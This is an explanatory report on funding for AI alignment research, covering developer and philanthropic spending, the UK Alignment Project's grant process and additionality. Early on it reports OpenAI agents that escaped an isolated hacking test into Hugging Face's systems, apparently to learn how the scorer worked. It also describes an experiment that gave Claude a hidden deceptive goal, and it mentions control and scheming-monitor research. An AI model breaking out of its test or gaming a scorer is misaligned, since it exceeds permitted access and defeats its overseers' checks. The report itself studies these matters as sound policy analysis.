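# Public funding of alignment research and its effect on total safety effort

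## Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that act as their makers intend, and how to keep those systems under human oversight when they might not. Its funders are the companies that build the most capable AI models, private philanthropists, and governments. A government can award public grants for particular research projects, or it can run a pooled fund that combines its own money with money from foundations and companies. The largest pooled fund, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, has over £27 million. Whether public funding leads to more research than would have happened anyway depends on how much companies and philanthropists spend, and on how they respond when a government starts funding the work.

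Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example of alignment research at Anthropic in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, planned a version of the company's Claude model with a goal, hidden from its users, of using the word "paperclip" as many times as possible. He wanted to find out whether standard training, which uses human judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour, would remove the deception.

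Misaligned behaviour also occurs when nobody has planned it. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and were supposed to be working in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after the discovery. Anthropic now warns investors that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". This is the first of 88 risk factors in its share-sale documents, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the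 head-spinning numbers* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In November 2026 the newest included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both listed as recent releases in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. In this report, "developers" are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and therefore inspect and retrain. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on hacking tasks in October 2026, scored about as well on them as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A university group can inspect and retrain an open-weight model on its own computers, but it can study a closed frontier model only in the ways the developer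 permits.

The value of extra alignment research depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary engineering would produce well-behaved systems anyway, doubling the research effort might raise the chance of success from 97% to 98%. If the problem is close to impossible in the years available, doubling might raise it from 1% to 1.5%. If success is possible but far from assured, doubling could raise it from 40% to 55%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which case is real, but a curve of success against effort has to flatten near 0% and 100%, so most of the gain from added effort lies in the middle. Someone confident of either extreme has little reason to care who funds alignment research, or how much.

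Total safety effort is all the money, researcher time and computing power that developers, philanthropists and governments spend on safety research. Safety research includes alignment research as well as other work, such as stopping people from misusing models. Most published figures cover safety research as a whole, and some cover a foundation's giving to all causes.

### Developers

No itemised safety budget from a frontier developer is publicly known. Anthropic had an obvious opportunity to publish one as it prepared to sell shares to the public, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which covers the draft prospectus, reports that the company did not disclose its spending on safety research. The article also reports that Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing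 power, money and skilled people.

Outsiders therefore rely on proxies. The closest to a budget is the share of computing power, or compute, used for safety. This figure comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how developers allocate compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. It also cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its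 AI R&D work*, 2026). Ghaffary, however, describes the figures as the share going to "safety monitoring", which would be a narrower activity than safety research. The figures cover only one week at one company, and Anthropic measured them itself.

*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, which includes running Claude for paying customers. If half of that went to research, and the July week was typical, safety work received about $270 million of compute in those six months. If only a fifth went to research, the figure is about $107 million. Both fractions are guesses, so the result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Still, the lower figure is about three times the whole Alignment Project, and it covers only one developer's compute for half a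 year, without salaries.

Staff numbers are a second proxy for safety effort. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026; also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*) reports figures from Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, because the developers declined to provide any. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

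That count has errors in both directions. Glass.ai included people with generic job titles, participants in bug-bounty schemes and fellows on temporary contracts, and it counted work on security and users' mental health as safety, so the number of alignment researchers must be smaller. But a search of public profiles also misses people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered a better one, and Anthropic objected that all its key teams do safety work. Anthropic's workforce has also been growing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites the public prospectus for a total of about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, six months after the Glass.ai count, so dividing 119 by that total would be misleading. A headcount also doesn't measure what each person costs, and a researcher who runs large experiments can cost far more in compute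 than in pay.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) took a third approach. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The curves he fitted for each company over time showed safety's share of publications falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind.

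The Anthropic result surprised Finke, and it may be an artefact. A reader of the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. Another reader made the more fundamental point that developers publish little of the work that makes their frontier models more capable, so safety papers make up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do. Google DeepMind also releases a lot of natural-science research, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to its language models. Finke himself stresses that the method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

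He recommends the Future of Life Institute's company grades as a much better measure than his own. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads in five of six domains, OpenAI leads in risk assessment, and Mistral comes last. The grades cover conduct, such as transparency and governance. A company might raise its grades by publishing a better policy at almost no cost, and the grades cannot be added to a total of safety spending.

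An announced share is weaker evidence than any of these. Mint recounts that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research under its "Superalignment" team, which was gone within a year. Better data would need regular measurement on a common standard. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for AI research performed by AI systems, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. According to the paper, existing data may not capture whether such automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

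### Philanthropists

Foundations publish far more about their spending. The largest funder among them by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, very few philanthropists thought seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

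The fullest list of other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a small funder. Manifund last updated it on November 1, 2026, and warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. The bulletin gives $409 million for Coefficient in 2025, based on the public grant lists of two of the foundation's funds. Of that total, $85 million is from a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. The public lists also leave out some of the foundation's largest recent AI grants. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is safer to use for AI safety, but it counts commitments, which can cover several years. For example, the research group Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

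Coefficient does not separate out how much of this is for alignment, and its category includes security and training programmes. One grant is clearly for alignment. In 2026 the foundation approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient's giving to all causes, including global health and farm animals, came to over $1 billion in 2025. That total is easy to confuse with the $1 billion the foundation now expects to commit to AI safety.

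The rest of Manifund's list needs the same care. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to invest more than $1 billion over a year across several programmes, with medicine among its priorities. The relevant programme, "AI resilience", funds model safety alongside biological defence, cyber-defence and work on the effects of AI on young people. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Manifund extrapolated from that figure to estimate $250 million for the year. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, spends more of its AI money on beneficial uses and on speeding up AI than on safety. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, but across interests that include animal welfare.

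Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so its figures cover money it directs but does not own. One of its staff put the 2025 amount at over $60 million. The $200 million for 2026 was an aim stated in recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, keeps better records. In its main round for 2026, it recommended $63 million across 115 grants, most of them on AI, with Tallinn paying $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million.

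Moskovitz's presence there shows why a grand total may count some money twice. Manifund's rows add up to about $570 million for 2025, or $510 million with Coefficient's own figure, and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. But Moskovitz is also the main source of Coefficient's money, and he and Tallinn both back Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme of the same type. Coefficient also funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Manifund thinks these overlaps are too small to change the total much. Adding research groups' income to funders' grants would cause more double counting. For example, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but its backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are all already in the total.

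Companies also give money and compute to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of somewhat over $10 million in 2023, but it has announced no new grantees in 2026, and Manifund judges that it is winding down. In October 2026, Nvidia committed compute that it valued at $250 million over five years to research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents. Larger private sums may follow. A recruitment post for Coefficient, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, some of it as investments, but this money can't be counted as funding yet.

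### Governments

The government figures are the least complete. A full total would include dedicated grant programmes, the budgets of government AI institutes, and the part of ordinary science funding that goes to safety. Manifund's bulletin lists two of these grant programmes. The Alignment Project has £27 million, but not all of it is public money. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, and no breakdown by funder is public. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays university-led teams to work on AI interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its second cycle offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million each.

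The 2026 column in the table mixes completed rounds with forecasts. Only the Alignment Project row is explicitly for alignment, and the rows do not add up to a total.

| Funder | What the figure covers | 2025 | 2026 | Reliability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety share of AI research compute | – | About 6% in one July week | Moderate: company's own measurement, excludes staff | Soni |
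| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | Full-time safety staff, broadly defined | – | 373 of over 11,000 in March | Low: outside estimate, three of the companies object | Mint |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | $351m | Over $1bn | High for 2025; 2026 is a forecast of commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | AI resilience, including biological and cyber-defence | $0 | $250m | Low: extrapolation, no list of grants | Manifund |
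| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety money directed for donors | $60m | $200m | Moderate for 2025; low for 2026, an aim since withdrawn | Manifund |
| Macroscopic | All its focus areas in 2026 | $30m | Up to $100m | Low: an upper limit, not only AI | Manifund |
| Astralis Foundation | AI safety and governance | – | About $100m | Moderate: over $60m in place by August | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly AI risk, some other causes | $35m | $64m | High, though small revisions continue | Manifund |
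| Lightcone Commons | First grant round | $0 | About $45m | Moderate: no results public by November | Manifund |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | AI safety | About $15m | $40m | Low: no annual accounts, a rival estimate for 2026 is $25m | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | AI safety programme only | $10m | $20m | High for 2025; 2026 is a guess | Manifund |
| Future of Life Institute | Eight grants | $7m | – | High | Manifund |
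| Alignment Project (UK) | Alignment research; public, company and foundation money | – | Over £27m in all | High for the total; the public share is unknown | Manifund |
| AI Forge (US) | University research on AI control, interpretability and related topics | – | About $1.5m per award | High per award; no total | Manifund |

### Additionality

A government that pays £10 million for alignment research does not necessarily raise total safety effort by £10 million. A foundation might have funded some of the same projects and now send its money elsewhere. Economists call this crowding out: a fall in other funders' spending caused by public spending. Crowding in is the reverse, a rise in other funders' spending caused by public spending, as when a company offers to match a grant. Additionality puts the two effects together. It is the rise in total safety effort caused by a grant, divided by the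 size of the grant:

Additionality = (G − F + D) / G

Here G is the grant, F is the fall in safety spending by developers and philanthropists that the grant causes, and D is the new money it draws in. In a hypothetical example, a government grants £10 million, a foundation cuts its own safety spending by £4 million in response, and a company adds £1 million. Additionality is then (10 − 4 + 1) / 10 = 0.7.

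A value of 1 means that the other funders did not react or that their reactions cancel out. A value of 0 means that the grant changed who pays but not the total. The value can exceed 1 if the grant draws in more money than it displaces, and it can also fall below 0. Pooled funds need particular care. If Anthropic's contribution to the Alignment Project came on top of its other safety spending, it belongs in D. If the company took the money from its own safety teams, the contribution belongs in both D and F, and the two entries cancel.

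F and D are both defined relative to what would have happened without the grant, and the previous year is a poor substitute for that baseline. Coefficient's commitments more than doubled in 2025 and may almost triple in 2026. The foundation's explanation is that powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had thought and that more donors may be on the way, but an analyst who compared the growth with the launch of a British fund could mistake it for enormous crowding in. The table is also too imprecise to show modest crowding out. The two estimates of Coefficient's giving in 2025 differ by $58 million, while the entire Alignment Project is worth roughly $35 million, so a foundation could have withdrawn a sum equal to the whole fund without a visible change in these totals. The evidence therefore has to come from individual funding decisions, such as a foundation turning down a proposal because it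 expected a government to pay.

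## How the Alignment Project and similar programmes award grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 awards and an increase in total funding to £27 million.

Even the original £15 million was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* converts it to about $20 million and estimates that Coefficient Giving funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That estimate covers a much narrower category than the foundation's own figure for the year. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, also notes that the British government already had a bigger programme in a neighbouring area, the £59 million Safeguarded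 AI.

### Backers and their money

Ten organisations backed the project at its launch, and six more joined in February 2026.

| Type of backer | At launch | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | AISI; UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | – |
| Public and research bodies abroad | Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
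| Companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS); Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Foundations, charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three kinds of support from the project: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud-computing credits from AWS, and investment by private funders in companies that work on alignment. The headline total may therefore include cash, computing time and venture capital. No breakdown is public, but a few figures narrow the range of possible splits.

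OpenAI's is the only cash contribution with a published amount. It provided £5.6 million of the £12 million that the project added in February, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives the sum as $7.5 million and reports that Renaissance Philanthropy administers it. Renaissance may therefore be listed as a backer for administering this money, without having contributed any of its own.

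The fourteen backers other than OpenAI and AWS contributed about £16 million if the total includes all the AWS credits, or about £21 million if it excludes them. The launch figures give a tighter upper limit for the British share. Without the credits, the original fund held about £10 million, which came from the three UK bodies and six other backers. British public money in the project therefore came to less than £10 million, or less than £15 million if the launch figure never included the credits, unless the UK bodies contributed more later.

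The credits are also hard to value. AWS sets its own prices, so £5 million of credits probably costs Amazon less than £5 million, and researchers can't use them to pay salaries. Transformer reports that Anthropic also supplied computing resources, but again gives no amount. The amount of venture capital is unknown, and it is unclear whether any of it counts towards the £27 million.

These gaps affect any estimate of additionality. If the UK bodies added nothing after the launch, treating the whole pool as British public spending would overstate the public grant by at least £12 million.

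### From application to award

Applicants to the Alignment Project had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. It also asked for up to five earlier pieces of relevant research. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. AISI also offered to find host organisations for independent researchers. It checked each applicant's legal registration and finances before scientific review.

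AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It had planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. Each application could be up to 1,200 words long, so meeting that date could mean reading nearly a million words in seven days, as well as checking the organisations.

AISI judged the proposals on five criteria, and an application had to pass all of them:

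- **Relevance.** The research had to address the project's aims.
- **Feasibility.** The plan needed clear objectives and a method that could work within the time and budget.
- **Innovation.** AISI wanted new approaches and said that proposals should go beyond incremental improvements.
- **Actionability.** The research had to produce tangible outputs, with a plan for getting them to people who could use them.
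- **Capacity.** The team needed a suitable record and a reasonable budget.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad challenges. The first, which researchers usually call AI control, is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. The second is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The institute had no preference between theory and experiment. It accepted work on new threats as well as defences, and was open to non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities.

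None of the five criteria concerns whether the research would go ahead without the grant, so a proposal that a foundation would otherwise have funded could score full marks. Applicants did have to explain in the budget section why they needed the project's money and declare any funding from elsewhere.

Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a research sponsor, an AISI expert assigned to them. The sponsor commented on the scope, methods and risks, helped fit the budget to the research, and checked the finished proposal before submission. This help was probably most useful to people from other fields, such as an economist who had never worked on AI, because they could learn what alignment researchers already knew before a panel saw the proposal.

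The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives "advocacy bias" as the reason for keeping sponsors off the final assessment panel. A sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal may want it to win. The panel was independent of the sponsors and made recommendations to a selection board, which decided which proposals to fund.

This separation applies only to the last stage. The research sponsors also judged the expressions of interest, the stage at which almost nine in ten applicants dropped out. Ideas that AISI's own alignment researchers found unpromising never reached the independent panel, and AISI gave individual feedback only to shortlisted applicants. The portfolio inevitably reflects the preferences of a small team of specialists, although that team may well be the best available judge of alignment research.

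Each backer could score applications by its own criteria, in addition to AISI's five. This is understandable for a fund with sixteen backers, some of them investors, but it makes the awards harder to interpret, because a proposal might pass the panel and still not suit any particular funder. OpenAI said its money would not influence the existing selection process and would only pay for more of the projects that had passed it. It is less clear whether or how the other companies used their right to score. AISI's announcement of the awards mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, but no separate scoring by funders.

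AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, in eight countries.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Over 800 | – | 100% |
| Shortlisted for full application | 101 | About 12.5% | About 12.5% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | About 7.5% |

The percentages are slightly too high because AISI has said only that it received more than 800 applications. Most applicants were rejected at the short form, and more than half of those who passed it received grants. The 7.5% success rate also depends on how many people applied, and it does not show how many of the rejected projects were good.

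AISI planned to give its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. It announced them publicly three months later, at the end of an international AI summit in India, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined the project. AISI may have told some applicants earlier. The delay was plausibly because it was still raising money. After the first review, Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, appealed publicly for more funders because about 100 applications were very promising and the project was £13 million to £17 million short.

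### How much the project awarded

If the first 60 projects received all of the £27 million, the mean grant was £450,000, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. The official accounts differ on whether those projects received all of it.

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the £27 million would be "made available" through the fund. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used similar words on the same occasion. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page made the stronger claim that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

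The sum quoted for the project had also grown by then. Resolution, the research organisation that Irving and some of his AISI colleagues later founded, calls it the "£30m Alignment Project".

Irving's appeal allows a rough check. A £15 million fund with a gap of £13 million to £17 million implies that about 100 promising projects wanted £28 million to £32 million in total, or about £300,000 each. Sixty projects of that size would cost around £18 million, well below £27 million. The successful projects may have been larger than average, or budgets may have grown as applicants worked with their sponsors. The difference could also be computing credits, venture capital or money that AISI had not yet awarded in February. The mean grant can only be estimated from these figures as between £300,000 and £450,000.

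### Terms that shape the research

AISI recommended that projects in the programme last 6 to 24 months in general, but 4 to 6 months if AISI funded them directly. Six months is enough for people who already work together to run a set of experiments, or for a theorist to make progress on a well-defined problem. It is too short for a team that has to recruit first, or for questions that need several rounds of failed experiments. AISI gave no reason for the shorter period. Annual government budgets may be why, since a four-month project that started in early December would have finished around the end of the British financial year in March.

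The timetable also caused trouble with hiring. AISI wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of signing the funding agreement, and someone at its August 2025 webinar objected that nobody could recruit a researcher that quickly. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timelines, that it would consider later starts, and that it would not reject a strong proposal only because the team still needed staff.

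Grants can pay PhD students for work on a funded project, but AISI does not intend them to cover a full four-year PhD, so students need another funder for most of that time. Training costs are ineligible because AISI expects teams to have the skills already. AISI also told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant expertise and completed work. The Alignment Project therefore attracts established researchers from other disciplines more easily than it trains new ones. For example, a mathematics professor can bring an existing group to an alignment problem for a year.

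AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A nonprofit with a one-year grant of £600,000 would need about £50,000 to cover its first month's costs before any money arrived, and more if a report were late. Most universities can cover that from their own funds. A new organisation without reserves may struggle, even though the grant eventually covers 100% of its eligible costs. Those costs include pay, materials, software and computing, travel, and a restricted share of overheads. Lobbying is ineligible, and so is equipment mainly for use after the project ends.

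Universities and nonprofits receive grants, while companies may instead receive investment in exchange for shares. British subsidy rules also limit a business to £315,000 of a certain type of public support over three financial years, so a company could not simply receive a £1 million government grant.

Researchers own the intellectual property they create but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. Publication rules vary by funder, and AISI advised applicants to check before releasing results. Projects backed by venture capital may have commercial information to protect, but the fund aims to advance the whole field, and results kept inside one company don't help other researchers.

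Besides money, AISI offers grantees credits for cloud computing and for sending prompts to commercial models, and it will consider dedicated hardware when a project needs it for security. The research sponsor typically stays in touch through monthly calls. For a group new to alignment, regular contact with a specialist could be as valuable as some of the funding, provided the specialist stays in the job.

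### What the grants pay for

The 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory (the mathematical study of how systems learn from data), economics, cognitive science and other fields. OpenAI also lists game theory, cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how much computation problems require). AISI describes three projects in detail, but it chose them to illustrate the range, so they may not be typical.

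The first is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build a system that is safe by design. One part of the project tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it, so that a model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to absorb bad behaviour from human writing. Another part divides reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own, because a system without goals is less likely to deceive anyone. The exchange is useful for oversight only if it reflects what the components actually compute, which is one of the harder things to establish about any language model.

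Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and in the selection process it describes, they have no vote on individual grants. AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage. But alignment is a small field, so when a funder wants leading researchers as advisers, they or their colleagues will often be applicants too.

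The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the second project. They work on mechanism design, the study of which rules would lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome, and information design, the study of what each participant should know. In one part of the project, they model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what is lost and gained as it does. Another part concerns memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do with an employee, so rules that are impossible among people might work for machines. The project should produce a framework to help developers and policymakers choose the rules around deployed systems.

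Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford lead the third, which is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many parameter settings can do well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which of them today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If the researchers know how likely each kind of solution is, they may be able to shift the odds towards aligned ones. The grant pays for larger-scale tests, including whether a change to a transformer's attention blocks (the components that relate each word of a text to the others) makes training faster and better. A method that did this would be useful to anyone who trains models, for any purpose.

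Two of the three projects have leaders at American universities. The Alignment Project sets no limit on nationality or location, so a British fund may affect the research budgets of other countries more than Britain's own.

### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards, it promised to open applications for another round in the summer of 2026. The government said the same, and in March the project's website still listed an expected summer reopening. By 13 August, AISI had updated the website, *The Alignment Project*, to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. It doesn't appear to have opened a replacement for alignment research since.

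The notice gives no reason, but a lack of money is one possibility. If the first round did use the whole £27 million, a second round needed new contributions from the backers, and the promise in February may have depended on raising them.

Staff departures may also explain why AISI cancelled the second round. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the theory of how neural networks learn, to start an organisation called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its founders include Irving and two other members of the AISI team, with more to follow. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project, read its applications and provided its expertise, so a second round would have been much harder without them. The timing fits this explanation, but neither AISI's notice nor Resolution's launch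 post links the departures to the cancellation, and AISI could have had unrelated reasons.

The departures may also affect the first round. A two-year project that began in early 2026 will run until 2028, and its team expected a research sponsor from AISI throughout. Some teams may have had to adjust to a new sponsor. AISI has said that extra funding for existing projects is possible but not guaranteed. Without another round, a team whose work goes well will probably need foundation funding to continue. AISI told applicants rejected in 2025 that they could revise their proposals and try again, but they have nowhere to resubmit them.

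A foundation can award a grant faster than the Alignment Project does. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took more than five months from its application deadline to its announcement. The comparison somewhat favours the foundation, because it was assessing one organisation with well-known leaders while AISI was sorting through 800 applications from strangers. But Coefficient was also faster because it did not need to consult fifteen other backers.

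The grant consists of a guaranteed $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. It all goes to one organisation, Resolution, which hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's research interests include oversight methods, learning theory, mechanism design and Scientist AI, so they overlap with the Alignment Project's awards. A small part of the money is for grants to outside researchers. This could replace a little of what the second round would have offered, though the founders will choose the recipients without a government panel.

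### Other grant programmes

AISI ran other grant schemes before the Alignment Project. The first, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on how society can withstand failures of AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy. In March 2025, AISI launched the Challenge Fund for research on the security and misuse of AI. Like the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund has a two-stage procedure, a research sponsor and payment in arrears, but its grants are smaller and companies cannot apply.

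ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is more specialised than the Alignment Project, which funds many approaches. ARIA funds ambitious research for the British government, and this programme supports teams in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) and related areas of mathematics, with the aim of providing rigorous assurances about AI systems. In late September 2026 the menu on ARIA's *Funded projects* page still marked the programme's funding as open, so British public funding for related research continued after the Alignment Project's first round.

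| Programme | Money | Who may apply | Dates and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led pool) | Over £27m; usually £50,000 to £1m each | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | Opened July 2025; closed, no similar round likely in 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Universities and nonprofits in any country | Opened March 2025; current status unclear | UK AI Security Institute |
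| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | 20 projects | Researchers on risks to society | Closed to applications | UK AI Security Institute |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | Teams in formal verification and related fields | Announced 2024; marked open in September 2026 | Transformer; ARIA |
| AI Forge (US) | About $1.5m each for one year | University-led teams | Second cycle in 2026 | Manifund |
| Technical AI safety call (Coefficient Giving) | $40m | Proposals in 21 research areas | Launched 2025; current status unclear | Longterm Wiki |
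| AI Safety Fund (industry body) | Over $5m for one group of 11 grantees | Varied by call | No new grantees in 2026; probably winding down | Frontier Model Forum; Manifund |

The row for Coefficient Giving is the least certain because it comes from a third-party page, Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. The page puts the foundation's 2024 AI safety spending at about $50 million, less than a third of the foundation's own figure for a broader category. It also reports that the foundation answered expressions of interest within two weeks. If the page is right, the foundation's call was larger than the Alignment Project, and some of the same researchers could have applied to both.

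The industry fund supported a different mix of research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists an Apollo Research project on monitors that detect scheming in AI agents, which is close to the Alignment Project's interest in control. It also lists work at the California Institute of Technology on detecting biological threats, which is safety research but not alignment research. The mean award was a little over $450,000, similar to the lower estimate for the Alignment Project in dollars.

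Unlike the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Grants* page. This additionality condition is right for a public funder that wants to avoid paying for work a foundation would have supported, but it is very hard to enforce. Every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant, and AISI cannot observe what would have happened to a funded project if it had been rejected. AISI could ask applicants which other funders they had approached, and later check whether rejected projects went ahead with someone else's money. The 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund would be a suitable group for that check.

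## The view that public grants pay for research nobody else would fund

The founders of the Alignment Project believe that companies leave important alignment research undone. In the UK government's launch announcement, Irving called the field "under-resourced" and said it was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI development. He and his AISI colleagues base their case on the economics of basic research, the danger that developers' methods will all fail for the same reason, and the ideas that people from other fields could bring. OpenAI accepts much of this case, even though it is one of the companies in question.

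### Basic research and free riders

The economic argument for this view predates alignment research. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson observed that basic research often proves useful in areas nobody predicted, and to firms other than the one that paid for it. A company weighs a project's cost against its own expected profit, so it turns down some projects that would benefit society as a whole. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow added that research is risky and its results are hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. He concluded that firms in a free market would invest too little in research, especially basic research.

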